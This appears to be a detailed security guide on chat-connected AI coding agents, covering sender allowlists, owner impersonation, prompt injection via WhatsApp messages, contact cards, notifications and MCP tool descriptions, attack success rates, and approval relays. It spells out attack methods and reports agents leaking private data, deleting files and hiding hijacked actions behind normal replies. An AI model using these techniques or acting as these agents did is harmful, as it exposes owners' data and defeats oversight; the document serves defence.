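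The agents did most of what strangers asked. The two Claude agents ran shell commands, listed files and transferred data for a researcher who was not their owner. Another researcher told Ash, one of the Kimi agents, that an email had gone missing and that time was short, then asked for a list of recent messages. Ash returned the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and later the full text of nine.

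The agents refused some requests, such as one for their configuration files, but their decisions seemed to depend more on how harmful a request looked than on who sent it, which made them easy to mislead. A third agent, Jarvis, refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails. When the stranger asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it with the number included.

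In the impersonation test, a researcher whose requests Ash had already refused changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. Ash noticed that the account's user ID hadn't changed, and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier exchange and accepted the researcher as Chris. It followed the researcher's instructions to delete its memory and settings files, change its name and reassign administrative access. In a later test, a researcher used the same trick to make Ash email its contacts a false accusation against a made-up person.

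The study was designed to find failures, so it doesn't measure how often they occur. Several people tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one of them thought of opening a new channel. The agents also resisted other attempts to claim authority, including more than 14 variations on fake administrator tags. Both models are now well behind the best available ones, and a newer model might be harder to fool.

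A better model might not prevent the impersonation, because in the new channel Ash apparently had no trusted copy of Chris's ID to compare with the sender's. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent ID to the agent's standing instructions. This would help, but the model would still have to compare the IDs every time. These agents could also edit their own instruction files, so an attacker who fooled an agent could get it to replace the ID.

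It is safer for the gateway to compare the IDs in ordinary code. The researchers had deliberately let outsiders talk to the agents, so their results don't show anyone getting past a working allowlist. If the gateway had admitted only Chris's ID on Discord, Ash would not have seen the false Chris's messages. OpenClaw does check the sender's ID in code for commands reserved for the owner, such as configuration changes, but it treats an ordinary request like "delete these files" the same from every permitted sender. An owner who wants to let colleagues ask questions but not delete files therefore needs to give them a separate agent with fewer tools.

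### How the defaults compare

Many owners never change the sender policy, so the default decides who can reach their agent.

| Bridge | Unknown sender in a private chat | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, most platforms | Receives a pairing code; the agent doesn't see the message | Needs an allowlist entry |
| Claude Code, Telegram and Discord | Receives a pairing code until the owner switches to allowlist-only | Only listed senders |
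| Hermes, WeChat | Reaches the agent | Ignored |
| Hermes, WeCom (the business version of WeChat) | Reaches the agent | Reaches the agent |

Hermes is the outlier. In August 2026, Nous Research still listed "open", which accepts messages from anyone, as Hermes's default for private WeChat messages. Nous Research's *WeCom (Enterprise WeChat)* gives the same default for private messages and groups. Hermes's connection to Yuanbao, Tencent's AI assistant app, also accepts private messages from anyone unless the owner changes the setting.

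These defaults conflict with Nous Research's security design for Hermes, in which the first of eight layers of protection is deciding who may talk to the agent. A code audit by Open Agent AI Security (2026) explains the conflict. Hermes's gateway normally refuses senders whom the owner hasn't approved, but it skips this check for these three platforms because their code is marked as enforcing its own access policy. By default, that policy admits everyone.

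The danger on WeChat depends on whether strangers can find the bot's separate identity. Nous Research describes other people messaging the bot as a way to use it, and the agent behind it can run commands. The open default seems unnecessary, because iLink already supplies the owner's WeChat ID at login. Hermes could put that ID on the allowlist and refuse everyone else until the owner adds them.

The sample configuration can mislead owners who try to tighten the policy. Under a comment about restricting access, it sets the policy to "open" and then lists two allowed users. According to Nous Research's table of policies, "open" admits anyone, and the list applies only when the policy is "allowlist". The later documentation says that Hermes checks the list before processing a message, but doesn't mention that the policy must be "allowlist". The safest approach is to set WEIXIN_DM_POLICY to "allowlist"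 explicitly and then test it by writing from an account that isn't listed.

OpenClaw handles the same contradiction more cautiously. To admit everyone, the owner has to set the policy to "open" and put an asterisk on the allowlist. If the policy is "open" but the list contains only specific people, OpenClaw admits only those people. This protects an owner who changes one setting by mistake.

Permission to message a bot should not include permission to run privileged commands. According to an advisory in GitLab's database, OpenClaw once treated every sender as authorised to run such commands when the owner opened Slack direct messages to everyone. OpenClaw warns that commands are still effectively open on any channel whose allowlist is empty or contains an asterisk. Owners who run a public bot should therefore set the separate list of people who may give commands.

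### What an ID check can't catch

An ID check shows which account sent a message, but not who was using it. Someone who picks up the owner's unlocked phone, or who has logged in to the owner's Telegram account on another device, can write to the agent with the owner's real ID. Claude Code's iMessage channel needs no pairing for the owner's addresses, so anyone who can send messages from the owner's Apple account can instruct the agent.

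With OpenClaw, a thief may be able to keep this access after the owner recovers the phone. An optional plugin lets people connect OpenClaw's phone app by sending "/pair" to their Telegram bot, which replies with a single-use setup code that expires after ten minutes. If the connection to the gateway is encrypted, OpenClaw gives the new phone administrator access by default and approves its official apps automatically. A thief who used the owner's Telegram account to link another phone would no longer need the account. An owner who has lost a phone should therefore check the gateway's approved devices as well as the sessions listed in Telegram. Owners who don't need the plugin can leave it off.

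A screen lock, a passcode on the messaging app and a second password on the account make this kind of theft harder. A password that the owner types into the chat would add less protection, because the thief may find it by scrolling up.

Text messages are weaker still, because an attacker can forge the sender without taking over the owner's account or phone. The sending system fills in the sender's number on an SMS, and some services let customers enter a number that isn't theirs. OpenClaw supports pairing over SMS, and if the owner's number is on the allowlist, a forged text can pass the check. A signed webhook doesn't help, because the signature proves that the text-message service forwarded the message but not that the number was genuine. The agent's reply would go to the real owner, who might notice it, but the agent could already have run the command. SMS is therefore a poor choice for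 an agent that can use a shell.

WhatsApp allowlists in OpenClaw can contain phone numbers, which can pass to someone else. Phone companies reassign numbers that people give up, and a criminal can persuade a phone company to move a number to a new SIM card. In either case, the new holder may be able to register the number with WhatsApp and send messages that pass the allowlist check, much as the next holder of a Telegram username could. Owners can reduce this risk by removing a number from the list when the person stops using it and by turning on WhatsApp's two-step PIN for their own number.

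Finally, a bridge can rely on a sender's name that no platform has verified. In Anthropic's example server for developers, incoming requests carry a header called X-Sender, which the server compares with its allowlist. The program making the request writes the header, so any program on the computer that knows a listed name can use it. This is acceptable in a demonstration that developers run on their own machine, but not in a bridge that accepts messages from other systems. A developer who adapts the example could give each caller a different secret and have the server identify the sender by that secret instead of the header.

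## Hostile instructions inside messages

A correct sender check doesn't stop prompt injection, because an outsider's text can arrive inside a permitted person's message. The owner or a colleague on the allowlist may forward a customer's complaint, attach a PDF or paste a link.

### Taking orders and reading the inbox

The number of outsiders who can try this depends on which messages the bridge lets the agent read. Claude Code's Telegram channel passes on only what people on its allowlist write to the bot, so a stranger has to get one of them to forward each hostile message.

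A bridge such as whatsapp-mcp exposes the agent to far more people. It is an MCP server that lets an agent search the owner's WhatsApp contacts and read and send messages. When the owner asks what they missed overnight, the agent fetches messages from everyone who wrote. No allowlist applies, because the messages arrive as tool results, not commands. Anyone who knows the owner's phone number can send text for the model to read, as often as they like.

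*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an owner who asks OpenClaw to summarise recent Slack conversations and draw up a to-do list. An attacker has posted an ordinary-looking message in a public channel, with an instruction hidden in invisible characters. Following it, the agent could send the summary to the attacker and still give the owner a normal to-do list.

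Jin and colleagues measure OpenClaw against the Rule of Two, a guideline that an agent should have at most two of three things: text from untrusted sources, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change something outside itself. OpenClaw has all three by design. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, warns about agents with a similar combination of private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out.

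Even if a bridge accepts orders only from its owner, untrusted text can still reach the agent when the owner forwards a message. Each attempt then depends on the owner, which matters a great deal when an attacker needs dozens of attempts. An agent that summarises an inbox rarely needs a shell, so an owner who wants both inbox summaries and shell access can use a separate agent for each.

### Two attacks on a WhatsApp server

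Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes two attacks from April 2025. The researchers connected whatsapp-mcp to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They did not name the model Cursor was using, which newer models will have surpassed by now.

In the first attack, the owner had also installed an attacker-controlled MCP server with a tool that returned a fact of the day. Every MCP tool has a written description that the model uses to decide when to call the tool. The server showed a harmless description when the owner approved the tool, then replaced it the second time the server started. The new description contained instructions for the agent to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and add the owner's earlier chats to them.

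The agent did so without calling the malicious tool, because it had already read the tool's description. Sandboxing the attacker's server would not have helped. Cursor asked the owner to approve each message, but its window showed only an unfamiliar phone number and the start of the text, because a long run of spaces had pushed the stolen chats out of view.

The second attack, which Invariant Labs added two days later, needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the owner one WhatsApp message. When the agent listed the owner's chats, it read the message, followed the instructions in it and sent the owner's contacts to the attacker.

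This route was slightly harder because the instructions from the first attack didn't work unchanged. The researchers made the start of their message look like the end of a record in the chat list, so that the rest appeared to be outside any message. They suggest that training may have taught the model to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. Their experiments show that one message can be enough, but they didn't report how often the attack succeeded.

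### Contact cards and locations in OpenClaw

A year later, *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, by the security firm Imperva, described a related weakness in OpenClaw. Imperva's researchers ran OpenClaw with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's latest model at the time, and tried to make the agent download and run a program from a server they controlled. The program only created an empty file, to prove that it had run.

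They began by hiding the instruction at the bottom of an image, in colours that nearly matched the background. The model didn't follow it. They then put much the same instruction into three other things that people share in chats:

- the name of a shared contact
- the name field of a vCard, a standard file format for contact details
- the label of a shared location

All three worked. A phone shows only the first few characters of a long contact name, so the victim would see nothing odd. They might, for example, share the contact with their agent so it can look up the person's business.

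The attack relied on how OpenClaw turned contacts and locations into text. It put a contact's name and number between angle brackets, next to the owner's words. A contact name can itself contain angle brackets, so the attacker could close the bracket early and make the rest of the name look like something the owner had typed. OpenClaw already wrapped web pages in markers that labelled them as untrusted, but it didn't do this for contacts and locations.

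Imperva thinks the model resisted the instruction in the image because developers train against that familiar trick, and followed the one in the contact because contacts are a less familiar way to deliver one. That is plausible, but the contact also disguised the attacker's words as the owner's, which could explain the result too. Separating the two explanations would take a test that puts the instruction in an unusual object without the disguise.

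OpenClaw's developers fixed this in version 2026.4.23. The text of a contact, vCard or location now goes into a separate, structured part of the prompt for untrusted details, apart from the owner's message. Instructions hidden in these fields no longer appear to be part of the message, but the model still reads them and may still act on them. Imperva's researchers found similar patterns in other assistants and point out that no standard governs how messaging objects should be converted into text for a model.

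### WhatsApp notifications read by Gemini

Google's Gemini assistant on Android can read out notifications from other apps. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (June 2026) describes how researcher Or Yair used this feature to reach the assistant through WhatsApp, Slack or an ordinary text message. The attacker only had to make a notification appear on the victim's phone.

In the simplest attack, Yair could make Gemini announce an invented message from one of the victim's real contacts. He didn't need to know the contact's name in advance, because the hostile text included an instruction to use the first genuine name among the waiting notifications.

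Making Gemini act was harder, because Google had added protections after the same team attacked it through calendar invitations. An instruction to open the victim's smart windows the next time they said "yes" failed every time. Yair worked out that Google's check probably compared the victim's answer with the question Gemini had just asked. So he had Gemini ask the dangerous question in a language the victim didn't speak, or in link text that the voice assistant doesn't read aloud, along with a harmless question in English. The victim answered the harmless question, and the check accepted the answer as consent to the dangerous one.

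In the demonstrations, Gemini opened windows, joined a Zoom call that streamed the victim's camera, stored a false memory and scheduled a daily reading of the victim's messages. SafeBreach doesn't specify the Gemini version or how often the full attack worked. Yair reported the attack in August 2025, and in November Google confirmed that changes to its content classifier had stopped it. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

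These attacks on Gemini's voice assistant needed a spoken reply. A coding agent that reads the owner's notifications would receive the same hostile text, and on OpenClaw's default settings it could run a command without waiting for a "yes".

### Why the owner may not notice

An owner may not notice that an agent has been hijacked. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) tested four models and found that a successful injection can leave no trace in the agent's final reply. This depends on whether the agent returns to the owner's task after carrying out the attacker's, and an attacker can write the hostile text so that it does.

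*INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use tools, similarly found that OpenAI's GPT-5 often treated hostile instructions in files as a required step of the job. The model still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs in which it was attacked.

This is a particular problem for someone working from a phone, because the reply may be all they see. A correct answer to "run the tests" doesn't show that the agent did nothing else. The session transcript on the computer is better evidence, since it lists the commands the agent ran.

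### How often attacks succeed in late 2026

Recent measurements range from zero to more than 90%, largely because the testers allowed different numbers of attempts.

Tests with one fixed attack are at the low end. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 11 models on two sets of tasks. In each run, the researchers planted a message in something the agent read, such as an email. The message, written as if from the user, contained a request to do something else first, such as forwarding a security code to an outside address.

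With no added defence, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never complied, and Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max complied in fewer than 1% of runs. Reflection AI's own model, Beam, complied in 3.1% of runs on one set and 3.6% on the other. Older or weaker models did much worse. GPT-OSS-120B complied in 32.5% and 38.6% of runs on the two sets, and Inkling 1T in 43.4% and 45.4%.

Those figures are for an attacker who sends every model the same text and never revises it. *BrowseSafe++* (October 2026) measured the effect of revision on seven web-browsing agents. The original attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of 1,024 tasks. When an automated attacker could revise its text and try up to 64 times, it succeeded on 31% of tasks against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% against the other five.

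Attacks succeeded much more often when they only had to corrupt the agent's answer than when they had to change something in an application. The success rates were 41% and 8% against Sonnet 5, and 81% and 29% against GPT-5.5. The lower figures are more relevant to someone worried about shell commands, but a false report that the tests have passed can also do harm.

The security company Gray Swan's test of Beam comes closest to the case of a chat-connected coding agent. Gray Swan used 85 scenarios from coding agents and personal assistants, ran some of them in OpenClaw, and gave an automated attacker up to 200 attempts at each. According to Reflection AI, single attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios. Gray Swan had trained its attacker against Claude models, so one trained against Beam might do better.

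Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, suggest that coding is safer than operating a graphical interface. VentureBeat compares two results from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Extra safeguards reduced the 78.6% figure to 57.1%.

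For the newer Claude Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026) cites a coding figure of 0.41% from the June system card, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Both figures come from tests in which the attacker adapted its text and had 200 attempts at each scenario. Opus 4.8 has a higher coding figure than the older Opus 4.6, probably because the test was harder and not because the model is weaker. Anthropic also reported in June that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on an outside injection benchmark by Gray Swan. Anthropic has since updated these models twice, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the latest version in November.

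A good score also depends on how capable the attacker was. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that share notes while they search for prompt injections that work. The agents still found successful attacks on leading models, while an older open-source attack tool very rarely succeeded even against the previous generation. A developer who tested only with the older tool could wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

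### Where the 57% figure for OpenClaw comes from

Jin and colleagues state that OpenClaw was only 57% robust to prompt injection. That figure comes from *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and is much narrower in scope than it seems.

Hu and colleagues ran 34 test cases in six risk categories, and OpenClaw passed 57% of the cases in one category. The published pass rates and the total of 34 are consistent only if that category had seven cases, of which OpenClaw passed four. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from about 18% to 90%.

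The group also mixes prompt injection with jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to break its rules. The case that Hu and colleagues present in detail is a jailbreak in which a user asks the agent to write to a supplier and blame a late payment on an invented bank review. The case includes no text from an outsider, so it is not evidence about hostile messages.

All 34 cases used one model, MiniMax M2.1, and the model matters more than OpenClaw does. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, tested OpenClaw with six models against 47 attack scenarios. Without an added defence, OpenClaw stopped between 17% and 83% of attacks, depending on the model, so a robustness figure for OpenClaw means little without the model's name. The scenarios also include disguised commands and attempts to leave the permitted folder, so these aren't pure injection rates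 either.

### How repeated attempts add up

A low success rate can still give a patient attacker good odds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time. The chance that 100 attempts in a row fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

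Hu and colleagues apply the same formula to an agent that handles many tasks a day. If 5% of tasks end unsafely, the chance of at least one unsafe result in 50 tasks is more than 92%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and published results show how far off the formula can be. The table compares the formula's predictions, calculated from the first-attempt rates in *BrowseSafe++* and the Opus 4.6 system card, with what the testers measured.

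| Model and number of attempts | First attempt | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, up to 64 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Haiku 4.5, up to 64 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to 64 | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |
| Sonnet 5, up to 64 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, 200 | 17.8% | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

Attackers who learn from failed attempts succeed more often than the formula predicts. An automated attacker can see how the agent responded and revise the text, so later attempts are more likely to work than the first. This is probably why GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5 did much worse than their first-attempt rates suggested.

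Repeated attempts help an attacker less when some tasks are much harder to subvert than others. If half of all tasks were easy to subvert and the other half impossible, an attacker would succeed on 50% of them with either one attempt or a thousand. For Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.6, there are apparently many tasks on which more attempts don't help. Some tasks are vulnerable whatever the model. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 284 of the 1,024 tasks.

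One attempt can also prevent later ones, because an owner who notices a strange message may block the sender. Attackers can avoid this risk by testing messages in private first. OpenClaw is free to download and many models are available to anyone who pays, so an attacker can set up a similar agent, make hundreds of attempts and send the victim only the text that worked. The success rates after 64 or 200 attempts are therefore a better guide to the risk from a determined attacker than the rate after one, even on a bridge that strangers can reach only once.

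### Marking text as untrusted

The cheapest defence is to label outside text and tell the model to treat it as data. Reflection AI tested a short policy of this kind, which it ships in the instructions for its own agent software. The policy states that only the user's request sets the task, and that the agent should ignore instructions it finds in tool results. These are the rates at which five of the models carried out the attacker's request, without the policy and with it:

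| Model | First task set | Second task set |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% → 1.1% | 45.4% → 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% → 5.2% | 38.6% → 11.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% → 0.5% | 10.0% → 0.7% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% → 0.0% | 17.0% → 0.5% |
| Beam | 3.1% → 0.3% | 3.6% → 0.0% |

That is a large gain from one paragraph of text, and none of the 11 models lost more than about five percentage points on ordinary tasks. An owner can add a similar paragraph to an agent's standing instructions in a few minutes.

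However, the evidence covers only the one fixed attack. Reflection AI cautions that the results don't measure robustness to attackers who adapt their text to the policy, and *BrowseSafe++* shows how effective such adaptation can be.

Attackers can also forge a label if it consists of characters they can type. Imperva wrote a contact name that closed OpenClaw's angle brackets early, and Invariant Labs wrote a message that imitated the end of a chat record. A bridge can prevent this by neutralising the label's characters in outside text, or by keeping that text in a separate field, as OpenClaw now does for contacts and locations.

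Forwarded text is a harder problem, because the bridge has to identify which words aren't the owner's. Telegram marks forwarded messages, and a bridge can pass that mark to the model. If the owner pastes a stranger's text into a message, nothing distinguishes it from the owner's words, and a policy of trusting the user's requests will also cover the pasted text. Owners can help by stating in the message which part came from someone else.

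Labels are also awkward when the owner wants the agent to follow outside instructions. If the owner asks it to set up a project by following the documentation, the agent has to run commands that a stranger wrote. It must then judge which commands belong to the job, and an attacker can disguise a hostile one as a setup step.

### Input classifiers

A classifier is a separate program, often a small AI model, that examines incoming text and blocks or flags anything that looks like an attack. Its developer can update it without retraining the main model. It also has no tools, so an attacker who fools it gains nothing unless the agent also obeys.

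The best evidence for classifiers here is Google's confirmation that updating its classifier stopped the attacks Yair had reported. But Yair had found those attacks by getting around the protections Google added after his team's previous report, and another researcher could do the same. A classifier update may stop known attacks without stopping variations of them.

The figures for Opus 4.6 suggest a similar limit. Anthropic's safeguards cut the attacker's success rate after 200 attempts by about a quarter, but it remained above 50%. Jin and colleagues cite a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who tested 12 published defences of various kinds and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

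False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 pieces of text a day, one of them hostile, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The owner would get about ten false alarms for each real attack, and would probably start dismissing alarms without checking them. The problem is worse for coding agents, because ordinary documentation is full of commands that look much like injected instructions.

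Imperva's researchers tested OpenClaw and found almost no detection of this kind, which left the decision to the model. An owner who wants a classifier may have to add one.

### Training the model to resist

Developers also train models on simulated attacks to teach them to carry on with the user's task. Results on fixed attacks suggest this has worked well. DeepSeek V4 Flash followed the planted message in 17.9% of runs on Reflection AI's first task set, while its successor, V4.1 Flash, did so in none. Anthropic likewise reports that Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

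Training can protect the agent even when the bridge hasn't labelled the text, because the model may recognise a suspicious request wherever it appears. The owner only has to choose the model.

Training is weaker against attacks that the developers didn't anticipate. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored Imperva's hidden image but obeyed the contact card, and in *BrowseSafe++* the same model's failure rate rose from 3% to 93% once the attacker could revise the attack text. Sonnet 5 did much better under the same conditions, which suggests that developers can make attacks considerably harder, but it still failed on almost a third of the tasks.

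For most owners, the choice of model is probably the most useful of these defences, followed by a short policy that marks outside text as data. A classifier is worth having if the model's provider already runs one. Owners can save money on routine work by switching OpenClaw to a cheaper model in its settings, but this may weaken their protection. Shan and colleagues found that the same version of OpenClaw can stop most attacks with one model and few with another.

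## Approving the agent's actions by chat

Even a well-trained model sometimes follows hostile instructions, so an owner may want to confirm commands before they run. Claude Code's permission relay lets the owner do this from a phone. The relay is most useful in manual mode, because in auto mode a classifier makes most of the approval decisions. New sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode since August 14, 2026.

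### How a request reaches the phone

When the terminal dialog asks whether Claude may run the tests, permission relay adds four steps, which Anthropic sets out for developers:

1. Claude Code generates a short ID for the request, such as "kmwqz", and sends it to the channel server with a description and a preview of the command.
2. The channel server posts the request in the chat.
3. The owner replies "yes kmwqz" or "no kmwqz".
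4. The channel server recognises the reply as a verdict and passes it to Claude Code, which applies it only if the ID matches an open request.

The terminal dialog stays open while the chat request is pending. Claude Code acts on whichever answer arrives first, from the phone or the terminal, and closes the other prompt. A "yes" approves only the requested action.

The owner has to include the ID. The channel server treats a plain "yes" as an ordinary message to Claude, so the dialog stays open and the tests don't start.

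The dialogs for trusting a project folder and for using a new MCP server appear only in the terminal. Approving either can let in software or settings that someone else wrote, so it makes sense to decide at the computer.

### What the ID proves

The ID has five letters and never includes "l", probably because it looks like a 1 or a capital I. That leaves 25 choices for each letter, so there are 25⁵ = 9,765,625 possible IDs.

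The ID matches an answer to a request. For example, the owner's "yes" to running the tests may be delayed by a bad connection. Meanwhile, someone at the laptop approves the tests, and Claude then asks to delete a folder. When the late "yes" arrives, it carries the ID of the test request, so it can't approve the deletion.

Two requests in one session could get the same ID by chance. The probability is about 0.05% in a session with 100 requests and 5% in one with 1,000. Claude Code ignores chat answers that carry a repeated ID, so the owner has to answer at the terminal.

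The channel server posts the ID in the chat, so the ID can't serve as a password, and the sender check establishes authority. Anthropic warns that anyone on the allowlist can approve commands. An owner who adds a colleague to answer questions about the project therefore also lets that colleague approve a deletion. Someone holding the owner's unlocked phone can also approve commands. A stolen Telegram bot token isn't enough to approve them, because its holder can write only as the bot.

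Anthropic's sample server doesn't verify the sender header, which matters more once permission relay is on because the server also streams approval requests and their IDs at a local address. A program on the same computer that knew a listed sender's name could read an ID and approve the request itself.

### Seeing the real command

An approver can judge only the text on the screen. Before version 2.1.211, Claude Code cut the preview to about 200 characters. If a command started with a test run and uploaded a private file after that point, the phone would show only the test run.

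Short commands could mislead too. Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.211* (2026) lists a fix for previews in which special characters disguised the command. Some of these characters reverse text direction, some are invisible, and others look like ordinary quotation marks. An attacker who had hijacked the agent through prompt injection could have used them to make a harmful command look routine.

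Version 2.1.211, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.211* (2026) dates to July 15, neutralises these characters. It also reduces every run of spaces to one, which blocks the trick Invariant Labs used against Cursor, where a long gap pushed the stolen chats out of the approval window.

The same version shows up to 3,500 characters of each part of the input. If a part is longer, the preview shows its beginning and end and the number of characters omitted between them. An attacker can no longer hide something at the end of a long command, but could still hide it in the middle. An owner who sees that characters are missing should answer "no", or wait and read the whole command at the computer.

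The terminal had a similar flaw. Until early August, tabs or invisible characters could push part of a command out of view in Claude Code's approval dialog (Anthropic, 2026). Since August 18, the dialog has not offered "don't ask again" when it can't display everything that choice would cover (Anthropic, 2026). Since October 30, owners can't approve a call from the list of recently blocked actions unless they can read it in full. The same rule for chat would prevent owners from approving a command whose middle is hidden, but they would have to approve very long commands at the computer.

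Showing more of the command creates a privacy problem, because the preview goes through the messaging platform and stays in the chat history, along with any API key in the command. Since version 2.1.234, released in August, Claude Code has replaced keys and access tokens it recognises with "REDACTED".

Claude Code never masks text that contains shell syntax or the characters used in file paths and web addresses, because masking could hide something dangerous. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.234 Major Updates* (2026), this change stops masking from obstructing approval decisions.

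The masking misses secrets that lack a recognisable prefix or that contain spaces or line breaks, such as a private-key block, so a database password or a random OpenClaw gateway token would probably appear in the chat in full. Owners who see one there should replace it, since deleting the message may not remove every copy.

### How OpenClaw handles approvals

The owner first has to turn on approval prompts in OpenClaw. In the "ask" mode described in OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the agent can run commands on a permitted list, and OpenClaw prompts the owner to approve any others. The owner can reply in a chat with "/approve", the request's ID and either allow once, allow always or deny. Some platforms show buttons instead.

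On Telegram and Discord, OpenClaw has a separate list of approvers. Everyone in a group may see an approval request, but only people on that list can answer it, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced*. An owner can therefore let colleagues give the agent work without letting them approve risky commands. Claude Code's relay doesn't make this distinction. On platforms without a list of approvers, anyone allowed to give commands in a chat can also approve them there.

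OpenClaw also tries to make sure that the command it runs is the one the owner approved. It ties the approval to the exact command, the folder and the program. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw checks that the script hasn't changed since the approval. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could get approval to run test.py and then rewrite the file. The check covers only one file, so it doesn't detect changes to other files the script loads.

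This protection can block a simple request such as "run the tests". JavaScript projects often start their tests through a package script, a shortcut that can run several other programs. OpenClaw won't run a command under an approval if it can't identify the single file the command will execute. Its developers give package scripts as an example, and suggest using a sandbox for such work or explicitly trusting the command in advance.

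"Allow always" reduces the number of prompts but gives the agent lasting permission. Since version 2026.8.1, that permission has covered only the same command with the same arguments in the same folder. This limits the damage if an owner taps the wrong button.

If nobody answers an approval request within 30 minutes, OpenClaw denies it by default, while a Claude Code session waits until someone responds. OpenClaw never sends approval requests from scheduled jobs to a chat, because the same request could come up every time the job runs. It sends them to its own apps and control page instead, and denies them immediately if none of those is connected.

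Before OpenClaw version 2026.2.2, a program that could send messages through the gateway but had no right to approve commands could approve them anyway by sending "/approve", according to NVD's *CVE-2026-28473*. The gateway checked direct approval requests correctly, but GitLab's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* (2026) explains that it handled the chat command through an internal client with more privileges than the sender. OpenClaw's developers now tell owners to treat the right to approve as "remote-execution-grade authority", even when a program only shows a small approval screen.

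### How often people approve without reading

The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That doesn't prove users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic contrasts this with plans, 39% of which users reject, but people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

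A research company tested attention more directly in a controlled experiment, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

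Anthropic used this result to justify a change to its own product. The testers weren't risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home, though knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. Despite these doubts, the gap is large enough that asking the user to approve every command looks like weak protection.

The experiment didn't test approval by phone, which may be worse. Someone on a phone sees less of the agent's work than someone at the terminal, and people tend to answer notifications quickly. A hijacked agent can also rephrase a refused request and try again.

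Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so adding human review and requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. People who see only a few important prompts may do better than these testers.

### How far to trust the classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not web pages, files or Claude's own explanations. Text on a hostile web page may therefore mislead the agent, but it can't reach the classifier directly. A forwarded chat message may be more dangerous if the classifier treats the forwarded words as the owner's.

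The classifier also makes mistakes when no attacker is involved. In an early test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, the classifier missed 17%. It often detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed code changes hasn't necessarily authorised it to overwrite the project's history.

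Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the results to improve the classifier, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, made 720 prompt injection attempts, none of which succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for the classifier than it seems, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost all of these attacks without it. With approvals turned off, only 0.09% succeeded. The testers had developed the attacks against an older model.

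### Choosing a setting for unattended work

An owner who leaves Claude Code running can choose what happens when it reaches a command that would normally need approval.

| Setting | What happens when nobody is at the computer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode with permission relay | The session waits for an answer from the phone | The owner may approve without reading |
| Deny instead of prompting | Claude Code refuses the command and Claude continues | Some work may remain unfinished |
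| Auto mode | The classifier decides | It misses some dangerous commands |
| Approvals turned off | Almost every command runs | A hijacked agent meets almost no resistance |

Auto mode is probably the best starting point for routine work. The owner's permission rules still apply, so the owner can have Claude Code ask before a few serious actions, such as publishing code, and leave the rest to the classifier. Permission relay works better this way because requests are rare enough for the owner to consider each one carefully. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the owner. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

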